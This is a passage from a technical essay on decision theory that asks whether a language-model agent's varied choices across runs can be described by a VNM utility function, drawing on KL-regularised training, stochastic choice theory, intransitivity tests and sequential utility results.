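
- The runs have the same context when they choose. If the prompts numbered the runs, "run 1 fixes the bug, run 2 writes the tests" would gain 7 every time.
- Their random draws are independent. Two runs with identical draws would always pick the same job.
- The value of one run's choice depends on what the other run does. If the total were just the sum of what each run achieved separately, it would be linear in p again.
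- The policy serves the joint total.

The last condition is the hardest to establish for a real model. Two runs can work on the same project without sharing a goal, and a training process that scores each run separately doesn't directly reward the model for spreading its runs across different jobs.

### Randomness in place of memory

An agent may also be unable to tell two situations apart because it can't observe enough of its environment. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that in such environments, if policies can depend only on what the agent currently observes, the best random policy can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin.

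In one example, two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, and the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other. An agent that always takes the same action therefore earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that picks each action half the time averages 0 per step.

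If R = 1 and each reward is worth 10 per cent less than the one before it, the best deterministic policy of this kind is worth −8 and the random one is worth 0. Increasing R widens the gap without limit. But an agent that could remember its last action could alternate. At worst it would lose 1 on the first step and win 1 on every later one, for a discounted total of 8.

An agent that remembers its earlier actions can vary them deliberately, which works better than choosing at random. If the maintenance agent can see its own earlier actions, then a need to vary them within a run is a weak explanation for its 70 to 30 split.

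### Opponents who predict the agent

The two-line proof also assumes that the agent's policy doesn't affect what anyone else does. In matching pennies, the agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. If the agent is deterministic and the opponent can predict its choice, the opponent matches it every time and the agent always loses.

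If the agent picks heads with probability p and the opponent knows p, the opponent picks the side the agent is more likely to choose. The agent's expected payoff is 1 − 2p when p is above one half and 2p − 1 when it is below. On average, the agent loses 0.4 per game with a 70 to 30 split and nothing with a 50 to 50 split.

When the possible losses are unequal, the agent should choose between the options with unequal probabilities. Suppose the maintenance agent has time to inspect only one of two software packages, and an attacker who knows its policy will tamper with one of them. Missing the attack causes a loss of 7 in the first package and 3 in the second. If the agent always inspects the first, the attacker tampers with the second and the loss is 3. If it inspects the first 70 per cent of the time and the second otherwise, the expected loss is 2.1 whichever package the attacker picks (0.3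 × 7 or 0.7 × 3).

Randomising protects the agent only if the opponent can't predict the individual draws. At temperature 0, anyone with a copy of the model and its context can usually predict the choice. If the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the two-line proof applies again, and some fixed choice is at least as good as any mixture.

### Training that penalises distance from a reference model

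The maintenance agent's training may have rewarded a random policy even if nothing in its task calls for randomness. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonably good.

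The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π(y) be the new policy's probability of output y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability and R(y) the reward. Training then aims to maximise:

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which makes the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps:

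R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. Every output the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes. So for an agent with more than one possible output, the best policy is random whatever the rewards are.

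β determines how random the best policy is. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The best policy then chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1.

The ratio between two outputs also shows how much the policy inherits from the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as:

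ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (R(A) − R(B))/β

Very different rewards can therefore lead to the same 70 to 30 split:

| Reference model's split, A to B | Reward of A minus reward of B | β | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.085 | 0.1 | 70 to 30 |
| 70 to 30 | 0 | any | 70 to 30 |
| 90 to 10 | −0.135 | 0.1 | 70 to 30 |

In the last row, the best policy picks A most of the time even though training rewarded B more. GX-Chen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two should be equally likely at a β of about 0.132. In the simulation, the lower-reward answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and less likely at β = 0.10.

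The number of ways to express a choice also affects how often an agent makes it. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) imagines a language model with 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. A policy that weights responses only by their value gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the other response about 9 per cent. Similarly, the maintenance agent could pick A 70 per cent of the time just because it has seven equally good ways of announcing the bug fix and three of announcing the tests.

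### Why the training objective breaks independence

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, but the KL term contains π multiplied by its own logarithm. We can check what this does by treating J as the agent's ranking of lotteries over A and B. Take β = 1, a 50 to 50 reference model, and rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
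| Always B | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 73 to 27 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |

A for certain ranks above B for certain. Independence then requires A for certain to rank at least as high as a coin toss between A and B, since the toss differs only in giving B instead of A on one side of the coin. But the coin toss scores 0.5 and A for certain scores 0.307, so no VNM utility function over A and B can represent this ranking.

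The penalty is part of the training process, and the trained agent's preferences need not depend on its distance from an earlier version of itself. The penalty therefore doesn't show that those preferences violate independence.

Pitis keeps both expected utility and the random policy by separating chance from choice. Chance is randomness that the environment imposes, such as whether a bug fix works, while choice is the agent's own selection among its options. He applies the independence axiom only to chance, and adds conditions on choice probabilities and the value of a menu, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition behind Luce's formula. With at least three actions, his conditions imply that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and that a menu is worth its expected value plus a bonus proportional to the entropy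 of the agent's choice. This corresponds to the KL objective with a reference model that gives every action equal probability.

The bonus means that the agent values being able to choose. It would rather pick between two equally good jobs itself than have a coin toss imposed on it, even if the chances were the same. Pitis acknowledges that his theorem assumes this value and doesn't explain it. He also calls the condition linking choice probabilities to menu values a strong assumption. His result shows that a random policy can be consistent with VNM preferences over environmental lotteries, but not that any particular language model has such preferences.

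*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula without any preference for choosing. The reference model is a prior distribution over outputs, the reward is evidence about which outputs are good, and the best policy is the posterior distribution. On this interpretation, the 73 per cent in the example is a posterior probability and does not measure the value of having options.

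### How closely trained models match the optimum

Nobody computes the best policy exactly for a large language model, because there are too many possible outputs to enumerate. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as one approximate method. The policy it produces can be far from the best one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer with either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned the same reward, so the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Instead, all but one of the training runs with the ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, which the reference model already favoured. A policy that answers only 2 can't be optimal, because the optimal policy never reverses the reference model's ordering when rewards are equal.

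*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. This fits the two-line proof, because a random policy never has a higher expected reward than the best deterministic one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a language model can easily learn to produce one valid output every time but may be unable to match the ideal distribution over all valid outputs. With a small β, training then tends to narrow the model to fewer and fewer outputs.

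GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at a typical β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely. To get a 70 to 30 split from equal reference probabilities at that setting, the rewards would have to differ by only 0.00085. If the engineer knows that the maintenance agent's developers used such a small β, they can infer that the two jobs probably earned equal rewards and the split came from the reference model, or that training never got near the optimum. Such a finely balanced difference in reward is a less likely explanation.

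### Perturbed utility and deliberate randomisation

Economists have studied objectives of this form as models of people. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe an agent that chooses its own probabilities to maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear "perturbation". In the additive version, the agent maximises:

Σ p(y)u(y) − Σ c(p(y))

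Here c is a cost that depends only on the probability. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if the cost could also vary freely with the option and the menu, the additive form would fit any pattern of choices.

If c(p) = β·p·ln(p), the best probabilities follow Luce's formula, with each utility divided by β. The KL objective has the same form if u(y) = R(y) + β·ln π₀(y). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a policy at the KL optimum would therefore recover R(y)/β + ln π₀(y), up to a constant. This number combines the training reward with the reference model's existing tendencies, and choice frequencies alone can't separate the two.

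Other cost functions give different utilities for the same behaviour. With c(p) = p²/2, the agent picks A over B with probability 1/2 + (u(A) − u(B))/2 when the utility gap is between −1 and 1, and always picks A when the gap is 1 or more. A 70 to 30 split implies a gap of 0.4 under this cost function, compared with 0.85 under Bradley–Terry.

Economists had proposed a more general version decades earlier. In *Stochastic Choice Functions Generated from Deterministic Preferences over Lotteries* (1985), Mark Machina considered agents with a fixed ranking of lotteries that need not be linear in the probabilities. Such an agent may prefer a mixture of A and B to either one, and may therefore randomise on purpose, so its choices can vary under a fixed ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues developed this idea in *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019).

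Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment provides some evidence that people randomise deliberately. In one part, participants answered the same question several times in a row, and a large majority changed their answers even though they knew the question would be repeated. Neither forgetting nor a change of taste within a few moments easily explains this. Indifference could, so the result doesn't prove that the randomisation was deliberate. The experiment also doesn't transfer directly to separate runs of a language model, because a run has no access to the other runs' answers and so can't balance its own against them.

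Adding an option to a menu can distinguish deliberate randomisation from random utilities. Under any random utility model without ties, the addition can't make an existing option more likely, because a new option can only take choices away from the others. A deliberate randomiser may pick an existing option more often if the new one complements it. Suppose two runs of the maintenance agent together gain 4 if both write tests (B), 20 if one fixes the bug (A) and the other updates the documentation (C), and 0 otherwise. If only A and B are available, the best policy is always to pick B. With C also available, the best policy is to pick A half the time and C half the time, which gains 10 on average. Adding C therefore raises the frequency of A from 0 to 50 per cent.

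### What can carry a utility here

In all these cases, the values being compared are those of whole policies. Under the driver's formula, continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a coin and 1 for always continuing. The formula doesn't rank exiting above continuing. A driver who happens to exit is carrying out his policy, so he hasn't revealed a preference for exiting. Likewise, if one of the two maintenance runs happens to write tests, it is carrying out its policy and hasn't made an error.

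The driver still has an ordinary VNM utility function over where he ends up, with values of 0, 4 and 1. The paired runs have one over the state of the project, and the player in matching pennies has one over winning and losing. In each case, the best policy maximises the expected value of that function, given what the agent can observe and how others respond. The KL objective also scores every policy, but no set of utilities for the outputs ranks the policies the same way.

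Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, because suitable payoffs exist for any split. The payoffs of 7, 4 and 0 were chosen to make a 70 to 30 split optimal. The engineer should therefore identify the shared payoff, the opponent or the training penalty independently before calling the split optimal. She can then change the payoffs and see whether the agent's choices change to match. If two runs that both fix the bug gain 5 instead of 4, the best frequency of A rises from 70 to about 78 per cent. An agent that knows the payoffs and randomises for this reason should move towards 78 per cent. If the agent stays at 70 per cent, it is probably splitting its choices for some other reason.

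## A utility function for each run or one for all runs together

Suppose the engineer finds no shared payoff, opponent or training penalty behind the maintenance agent's varied choices, but still wants to give the agent a utility function. She must decide whether the function describes the choices within one run or the choice frequencies across all runs. To compare the two, she adds the documentation (C) to the list of jobs and offers them two at a time.

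Every run can be consistent when the population of runs is not, and the population can be consistent even if some of its runs are not.

### Consistent runs in an inconsistent population

Suppose that the agent ranks the jobs A-B-C from best to worst in a third of runs, B-C-A in another third and C-A-B in the rest. Within each run, it keeps to its ranking and chooses consistently between lotteries, so it has a VNM utility function for every run.

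| Ranking | Share of runs | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| B-C-A | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| C-A-B | 1/3 | A | C | C |
| All runs | | 2/3 pick A | 2/3 pick B | 2/3 pick C |

If we say the population prefers whatever most runs pick, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function for the population would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

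McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that individuals with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of majority preferences, including this cycle. One run that ranks A-B-C and one that ranks C-A-B give a majority for A over B, because both put A above B and they cancel out on the other two pairs. Doing the same for B over C and for C over A gives six runs, two with each ranking in the table. With ten jobs, the same method needs 90 runs and produces majorities of only 46 to 44. A cycle in the majorities is therefore poor evidence that any single run is inconsistent.

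### Inconsistent runs in a consistent population

Now suppose that every choice independently follows the order A-B-C with probability 0.7, even within one run. Across the population, the agent chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70 per cent of the time, so the order A-B-C predicts the more common choice in every pair.

A run that makes all three choices can still go round in a circle, in either direction:

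- A over B, B over C and C over A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147
- B over A, C over B and A over C: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

In total, 21 per cent of runs contain a cycle, and no utility function fits the choices in those runs.

The other 79 per cent of runs each fit some ranking, but only 34.3 per cent of all runs (0.7³) fit A-B-C. The rest fit another ranking by chance. For example, a run might pick B over A, B over C and A over C, and the engineer could write down a utility function with B at the top. That function would fit all three choices, but if she repeated the first question in the same run, the agent would still have a 70 per cent chance of picking A.

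Three choices are also a weak test of transitivity. Six of the eight possible sets of answers are transitive, so an agent that tossed a fair coin for each choice would give transitive answers in 75 per cent of runs. With five jobs there are ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers are transitive, so the same agent would give transitive answers in about 12 per cent of runs. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) recommends using as many options as possible for this reason.

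A single run could even contain a cycle without any randomness. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately, because those preferences aren't transitive. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was the most intelligent, followed by y and then z. In looks the order was y, z, x, and in wealth it was z, x, y. Anyone who chooses the partner who is better on two of the three criteria prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Seventeen students gave those answers. The maintenance agent could do the same if it compared jobs by urgency, difficulty and risk and chose whichever job was better on at least two. Each criterion would then correspond to a whole run in the table, and the cycle would appear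 inside every run.

### What one question per run leaves open

Suppose that the engineer asks one question in each run and gets two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. At least three different populations would give these results:

| Population | Majority for each pair | Runs with a cycle if she asks all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of runs rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B | 2/3 | none |
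| Every choice is independent and follows the cycle with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two thirds of runs always follow the cycle and one third always follow its reverse | 2/3 | all |

The figure of one third is the chance that all three choices follow the cycle (8/27) plus the chance that all three go against it (1/27).

Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) compares two invented data sets of 100 repetitions each. Every repetition in the first set is transitive and none in the second is, yet the sets' choice frequencies differ by at most one percentage point.

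Collecting more single answers doesn't help to distinguish the three populations, because all three produce the same frequencies however many runs there are. A few complete runs do help, since if a third of runs contain a cycle, the chance of seeing none in 12 runs is less than 1 per cent.

Independent choices can also come from a mixture of orderings. Suppose that the agent draws one of the three rankings in the first table at random before each choice. The ranking it draws puts A above B with probability 2/3, and likewise for the other pairs, so the results are the same as with weighted coins. A third of runs contain a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. Anyone who proposes a mixture of orderings should therefore say how long each draw lasts, because a run has a utility function only if one draw lasts for the whole run.

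Researchers differ on how long a person's preferences stay fixed. Regenwetter and colleagues treat each choice as based on a preference ordering newly drawn from a distribution. In Birnbaum's model, a person keeps one set of preferences through a block of questions and makes independent errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, infer several orderings for many language models, but each of their generations contains only one comparison, so their data can't show whether a model would keep the same ordering throughout a longer run.

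Repeating a question within a run makes it possible to estimate errors separately from differences between runs. Suppose that a share p of runs prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and each answer has an independent chance e of being an error. Then:

P(A both times) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

P(different answers) = 2e(1−e)

The second formula doesn't contain p. If 18 per cent of runs change their answer, e is 0.1. If the agent also picks A in 70 per cent of all answers, p must be 0.75, so three quarters of runs prefer A and a quarter prefer B. If every run preferred A and made errors 30 per cent of the time, the agent would still pick A in 70 per cent of answers, but 42 per cent of runs would change their answer.

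Studies of people often analyse each pair separately, partly to limit the number of parameters. With five options, a full description of how often each set of ten answers occurs has 1,023 free parameters, but only ten if all the choices are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend putting unrelated questions between the comparisons to make independence more plausible. Birnbaum replies that the available data fit independent errors better than independent choices. With language models, an experimenter can make the answers independent by starting a new run for each question, but this also removes any evidence of what stays the same within a run.

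The engineer should at least record which answers came from the same run. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued from a 1969 experiment that some people had systematically cyclical preferences between gambles. According to Birnbaum, Tversky's data no longer survive in a form that would let anyone check whether the cycles occurred within individual repetitions.

### When a run can see its earlier answers

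Asking all three questions in one run creates another problem. The agent has its earlier answers in its context, so it may give a transitive set of answers just to stay consistent.

Suppose that an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each when these questions come first in a run. Later in a run, it avoids completing a cycle whenever its earlier answers force the choice, and otherwise uses the same probabilities. If C or A is the last question, there are three possibilities:

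- It has already picked A over B and B over C (probability 4/9), so it must pick A.
- It has already picked B over A and C over B (probability 1/9), so it must pick C.
- Its earlier answers leave the choice open (probability 4/9), so it picks C with probability 2/3.

No run contains a cycle, so the agent looks like a population with three fixed rankings. But it picks C over A 67 per cent of the time when that question comes first, and only about 41 per cent (11/27) when it comes last. Under fixed rankings, the order of the questions would make no difference, so the engineer can detect this kind of conformity by changing the order.

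There is some evidence that earlier conversation affects later answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that recurred across 100 conversations with the language model LLaMA-3.1-Instruct. A non-negligible share got different kinds of answer in different conversations, and these differences were generally more common in conversations that stayed on one topic. Because the paper compared answers between conversations, it can't show whether the model was more consistent within one conversation than across several.

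Copying the context avoids some of the difficulty. The engineer can let the agent write its reasoning about the jobs, then copy the context three times and ask one question in each copy. The copies share the reasoning, but none contains the answer to another copy's question. If the reasoning has already settled the ranking, the three answers should be transitive. If the answers are still independent draws, each with a two-thirds chance of agreeing with the majority cycle, a third of the sets of three answers will contain a cycle.

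Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to describe what such a test could find. The model is asked to think of an object, which the player tries to guess by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model makes up each answer as it goes, consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. This couldn't happen if the model had settled on an object at the start.

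Shanahan and colleagues think the characters a model plays work similarly. The model starts with a distribution over possible characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds, but never fully commits to one. They are discussing base models, which have not yet had reinforcement learning, so the distribution may be much narrower in a finished product. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a shortened version of the game into a web application for students. The paper compares the model's behaviour to a version of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

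The game helps explain when a run acquires its ranking. Runs with the same prompt start from the same context, so their rankings can differ only because of the text the agent samples, which could be its reasoning or its first few answers.

In the population with three equal groups, the agent could pick A over B with probability 2/3, which leaves the rankings A-B-C and C-A-B equally likely. It could then pick B or C with probability 1/2 each, and make its last choice to fit. It would complete the ranking A-B-C with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as if it had drawn a ranking at random at the start. The two processes therefore can't be told apart from complete transcripts, but they can be by regenerating the second answer. An agent that had recorded its ranking in hidden reasoning would give the same answer again, while an agent with no record would pick B half the time and C half the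 time. Shanahan and colleagues mention such a hidden monologue as an easy way to make the model commit to an object.

They also hold that the underlying model has no preferences, and that a character can appear to have them only because the model plays it convincingly. On this view, a per-run utility function describes the character. They concede that the difference between an agent acting for itself and one merely playing a character that does so "starts to look a little moot" once the agent can affect the world through tools such as email. The engineer can fit a per-run utility function without settling this, because the fit requires only that the choices within the run are consistent.

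### A limit on what any mixture can explain

A mixture of orderings can explain a lot, but not everything. Whatever ranking a run has, it can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. The average over runs therefore can't exceed two either:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

If an agent's choices come from a mixture of orderings, the frequencies with which it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can sum to at most 2. Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. The same limit applies to the reverse choices, so the sum must also be at least 1. Both limits apply whether the agent draws a new ordering for each run or for each choice. For up to five options, some mixture of orderings fits the frequencies exactly if every set of three options satisfies these limits. With six or more options, the frequencies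 must also meet further conditions.

The population with two-thirds majorities has a sum of exactly 2, the maximum for a mixture of orderings. If each majority were 80 per cent, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of orderings could explain it. A run with a ranking contributes at most 2 to the sum, and a run with the full cycle contributes 3. If the frequencies stayed the same when each run answered all three questions, at least 40 per cent of runs would therefore have to contain the cycle.

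Random errors wouldn't make the mixture fit this example. If each question has its own error rate, which is below one half and the same in every run, errors pull each frequency towards 50 per cent. Without errors, the frequencies would be at least 80 per cent, so the violation would be at least as large. Errors can account for a violation when one of the three frequencies is below 50 per cent. Suppose that every run ranks A-B-C and makes no errors on the first two pairs, but picks C over A by mistake 40 per cent of the time. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, even though there is only one ordering.

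The answers of May's 62 students slightly exceed the limit. The students chose x over y by 39 to 23, y over z by 57 to 5 and z over x by 33 to 29. The three majorities add up to 129 answers, five more than 62 people with transitive answers could give, so at least five students must have had cyclical answers. The actual number was 17, which can be found only from the individual answers.

Satisfying the condition isn't evidence that the runs are consistent. In another of Birnbaum's invented data sets, with 200 repetitions, the frequencies of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.795, 0.6 and 0.595, which add up to 1.99, just within the limit. But 71 repetitions contain the full cycle, when about 55 would be expected if the choices were independent. Birnbaum's model fits the data almost perfectly if two thirds of the repetitions have truly cyclical preferences and a third have the ranking A-C-B,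 with an error rate of about 20 per cent for each choice. The best version with only transitive preferences fits badly.

### Averaging the runs' utilities

Averaging the runs' utilities would avoid cycles, because the averages are numbers and can always be ranked consistently. Suppose that 60 per cent of runs assign a utility of 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other 40 per cent assign 0 to A and 1 to B. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the population's utility function ranks A above B.

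But VNM utilities have no common scale across runs. If we double the utilities of the second group, so that B is worth 2 and A is still worth 0, the average for A stays at 0.6 and the average for B rises to 0.8. The population's utility function is now higher for B than for A, although every run would choose as before.

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that the members of a society and the society itself all have preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double one member's utilities and halve that member's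 weight, the sum stays the same. Weighting each group by its share of runs is therefore justified only if the groups' utilities are on a common scale.

A simple way to impose a scale is to give every run's best option a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. The result then depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the engineer adds C, which the first group thinks is much worse than both A and B. The first group now assigns 1 to A, 0.8 to B and 0 to C. The second group assigns 1 to B, 0.5 to C and 0 to A. The average for A is still 0.6, but the average for B is now 0.88, so adding an option that no run ranks first has reversed the order of A and B.

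The Bradley–Terry model sets its own scale by measuring utilities relative to the amount of random error. A run with large utilities on this scale rarely changes its answer, but the agent doesn't necessarily care more about the outcome in that run.

The engineer might instead measure how many minutes of the free hour each run would give up to get its preferred job. This gives both groups a common unit, but comparing the results assumes that a minute is worth the same to each. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) says that economics similarly has no "fully developed and widely accepted language" for information about utility beyond what standard revealed preference provides.

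Even with a common scale, the average utility function need not predict what any run does. Suppose the engineer offers a fourth job, D, which combines part of the bug fix with a few tests, and both groups assign it 0.7. On the original scale, D has the highest average, since A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4. Yet no run picks D when A, B and D are all available, because the first group picks A and the second picks B. The average could still help someone decide which job would suit the runs best overall. Averaging also causes trouble when runs discount the future at different rates, because the average then doesn't discount at a constant rate.

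### A probability distribution over utility functions

The engineer can describe the whole population without averaging utility functions. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2006) defines a random utility function as a probability distribution over VNM utility functions. The probability that the agent picks an option is the probability of drawing a function that gives it the highest expected utility, so the scale of each function no longer matters. In the example with two groups, a function drawn from the population has a 60 per cent chance of favouring A and a 40 per cent chance of favouring B.

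The main theorem of *Random Expected Utility* identifies which choice frequencies have this form. They must meet four conditions:

- Monotonicity: adding an option never makes an existing one more likely.
- Linearity: if the agent picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, replacing both jobs with C on the same coin toss leaves that figure at 70 per cent. This is the independence axiom applied to choice frequencies.
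- Extremeness: the agent never picks a lottery that is just a mixture of other options on the menu.
- Mixture continuity: choice frequencies change without jumps as the engineer gradually changes the proportions in which she mixes two menus.

Extremeness follows because randomising lowers expected utility unless the options are tied. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) shows that a single fixed utility function is a special case, in which choices vary only at ties.

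These conditions distinguish a distribution over utility functions from one utility function with random errors. Suppose that the engineer fits a Bradley–Terry model to an agent that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and treats its utilities as VNM utilities. The gap between A and B is 0.85. Replacing both jobs with C on the same coin toss halves the gap, so the two models predict different results:

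| Options offered | Random expected utility | Bradley–Terry with VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 70% A | 70% A |
| A or B, with C replacing either on the same coin toss | 70% for the lottery with A | 60% for the lottery with A |
| A, B or a coin toss between them | 70% A, 30% B, never the coin toss | 48% A, 21% B, 31% the coin toss |

The differences are large enough to measure. The engineer would need about 360 runs with each pair of options to tell 70 per cent from 60 per cent with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. The last row is easier to test, because under the Bradley–Terry model the agent would pick the coin toss in nearly a third of runs. A few such picks could still be mistakes by an agent that otherwise draws a utility function and follows it.

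Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem concerns the frequency of choices from one menu at a time, so it does not specify how long an agent keeps each utility function it draws. If repeated and copied questions show that the agent keeps one for a whole run, the engineer can assign a utility function to each run and a distribution over these functions to the population of runs. If the agent draws again at every choice, the distribution still predicts how often it makes each choice, but a single run has no utility function that would predict its next choice.

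## Choices made at different times

Suppose the maintenance agent gets two free hours in the same run. It fixes the bug (A) in the first hour and writes the tests (B) in the second. A utility function that always gives A a higher number than B can't explain this. The agent is still behaving sensibly, because a fixed bug doesn't need fixing again.

The VNM theorem covers the preferences an agent holds at one time, over lotteries whose prizes are complete outcomes. It does not cover a later choice. To apply it to a run with many choices, the engineer must first decide what counts as an outcome.

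### Final states, histories and rewards

The outcome could be defined as the state of the project when the run ends. Doing the two jobs in either order leaves the project in the same state, so a utility function over final states gives both orders the same number. This is often reasonable, but it leaves out anything that the final state doesn't record. If an operator wants the agent to ask permission before it deletes a file, the final state may not show whether it asked, because the file is gone either way.

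The outcome could instead be the run's whole history of states and actions. A utility function over histories can assign different values to a deletion with permission and one without, but it may need a very large number of values. A run with 20 steps and two possible actions at each step has 1,048,576 possible histories, even if each action has only one possible result.

A common compromise is to give each step a reward and add up the rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out which preferences can be represented this way in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They start with an agent whose preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four VNM axioms. Such an agent can value every history separately, so its best next action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

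They then add a condition called memorylessness. If two possible futures start from the same state, the agent ranks them the same way whatever happened before that state. With this condition, the utility of a history that begins with a transition t (a state, an action and the state that follows) and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h)

Here r(t) is a reward for the transition and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything afterwards. The proof uses the fact that a VNM utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Putting t in front of every possible future doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over those futures. The utilities with t in front must therefore equal the utilities without it multiplied by a positive constant, m(t), plus another constant, r(t).

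Suppose the agent can make the same change to the code with or without permission, and the project ends up in the same state either way. Without permission, the change has a reward of 3 but halves the value of later work (m = 0.5). With permission, it has a reward of 1 and leaves the value of later work unchanged (m = 1). If the later work is worth 2, acting without permission is better, because it gives 3 + 1 = 4 rather than 1 + 2 = 3. If the later work is worth 6, acting with permission is better, because it gives 1 + 6 = 7 rather than 3 + 3 = 6. No sum of rewards could produce this switch, because the later work would add the same amount to both options.

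For the utility to be an ordinary sum of rewards, the preferences must also satisfy a stronger condition, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. The agent can then optimise each part of a history independently. A still stronger condition, path-obliviousness, makes the route irrelevant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example of a task where only the result matters, and figure skating as one where the whole performance does.

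| Condition added to the VNM axioms | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the first transition, plus a multiple of the utility of the rest |
| Additivity | Sum of the rewards for all transitions |
| Path-obliviousness | Value of the final state minus value of the starting state |

In reinforcement learning, the "reward hypothesis" holds that a sum of rewards can express any goal. If a goal means a full set of preferences over histories, the result shows that the hypothesis requires more than VNM rationality and memorylessness. A researcher who infers a reward for each step from an agent's behaviour therefore assumes additivity, whether or not the agent satisfies it.

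These conditions also depend on what counts as a state. If the state is the project's code, memorylessness is hard for a language-model agent to satisfy, because its earlier output can affect what it does next. If the state includes the agent's whole context, memorylessness rules out very little, because different histories lead to different states. The engineer can nearly always satisfy the condition by putting more into the state, but she then needs more numbers, and each one explains less.

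### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

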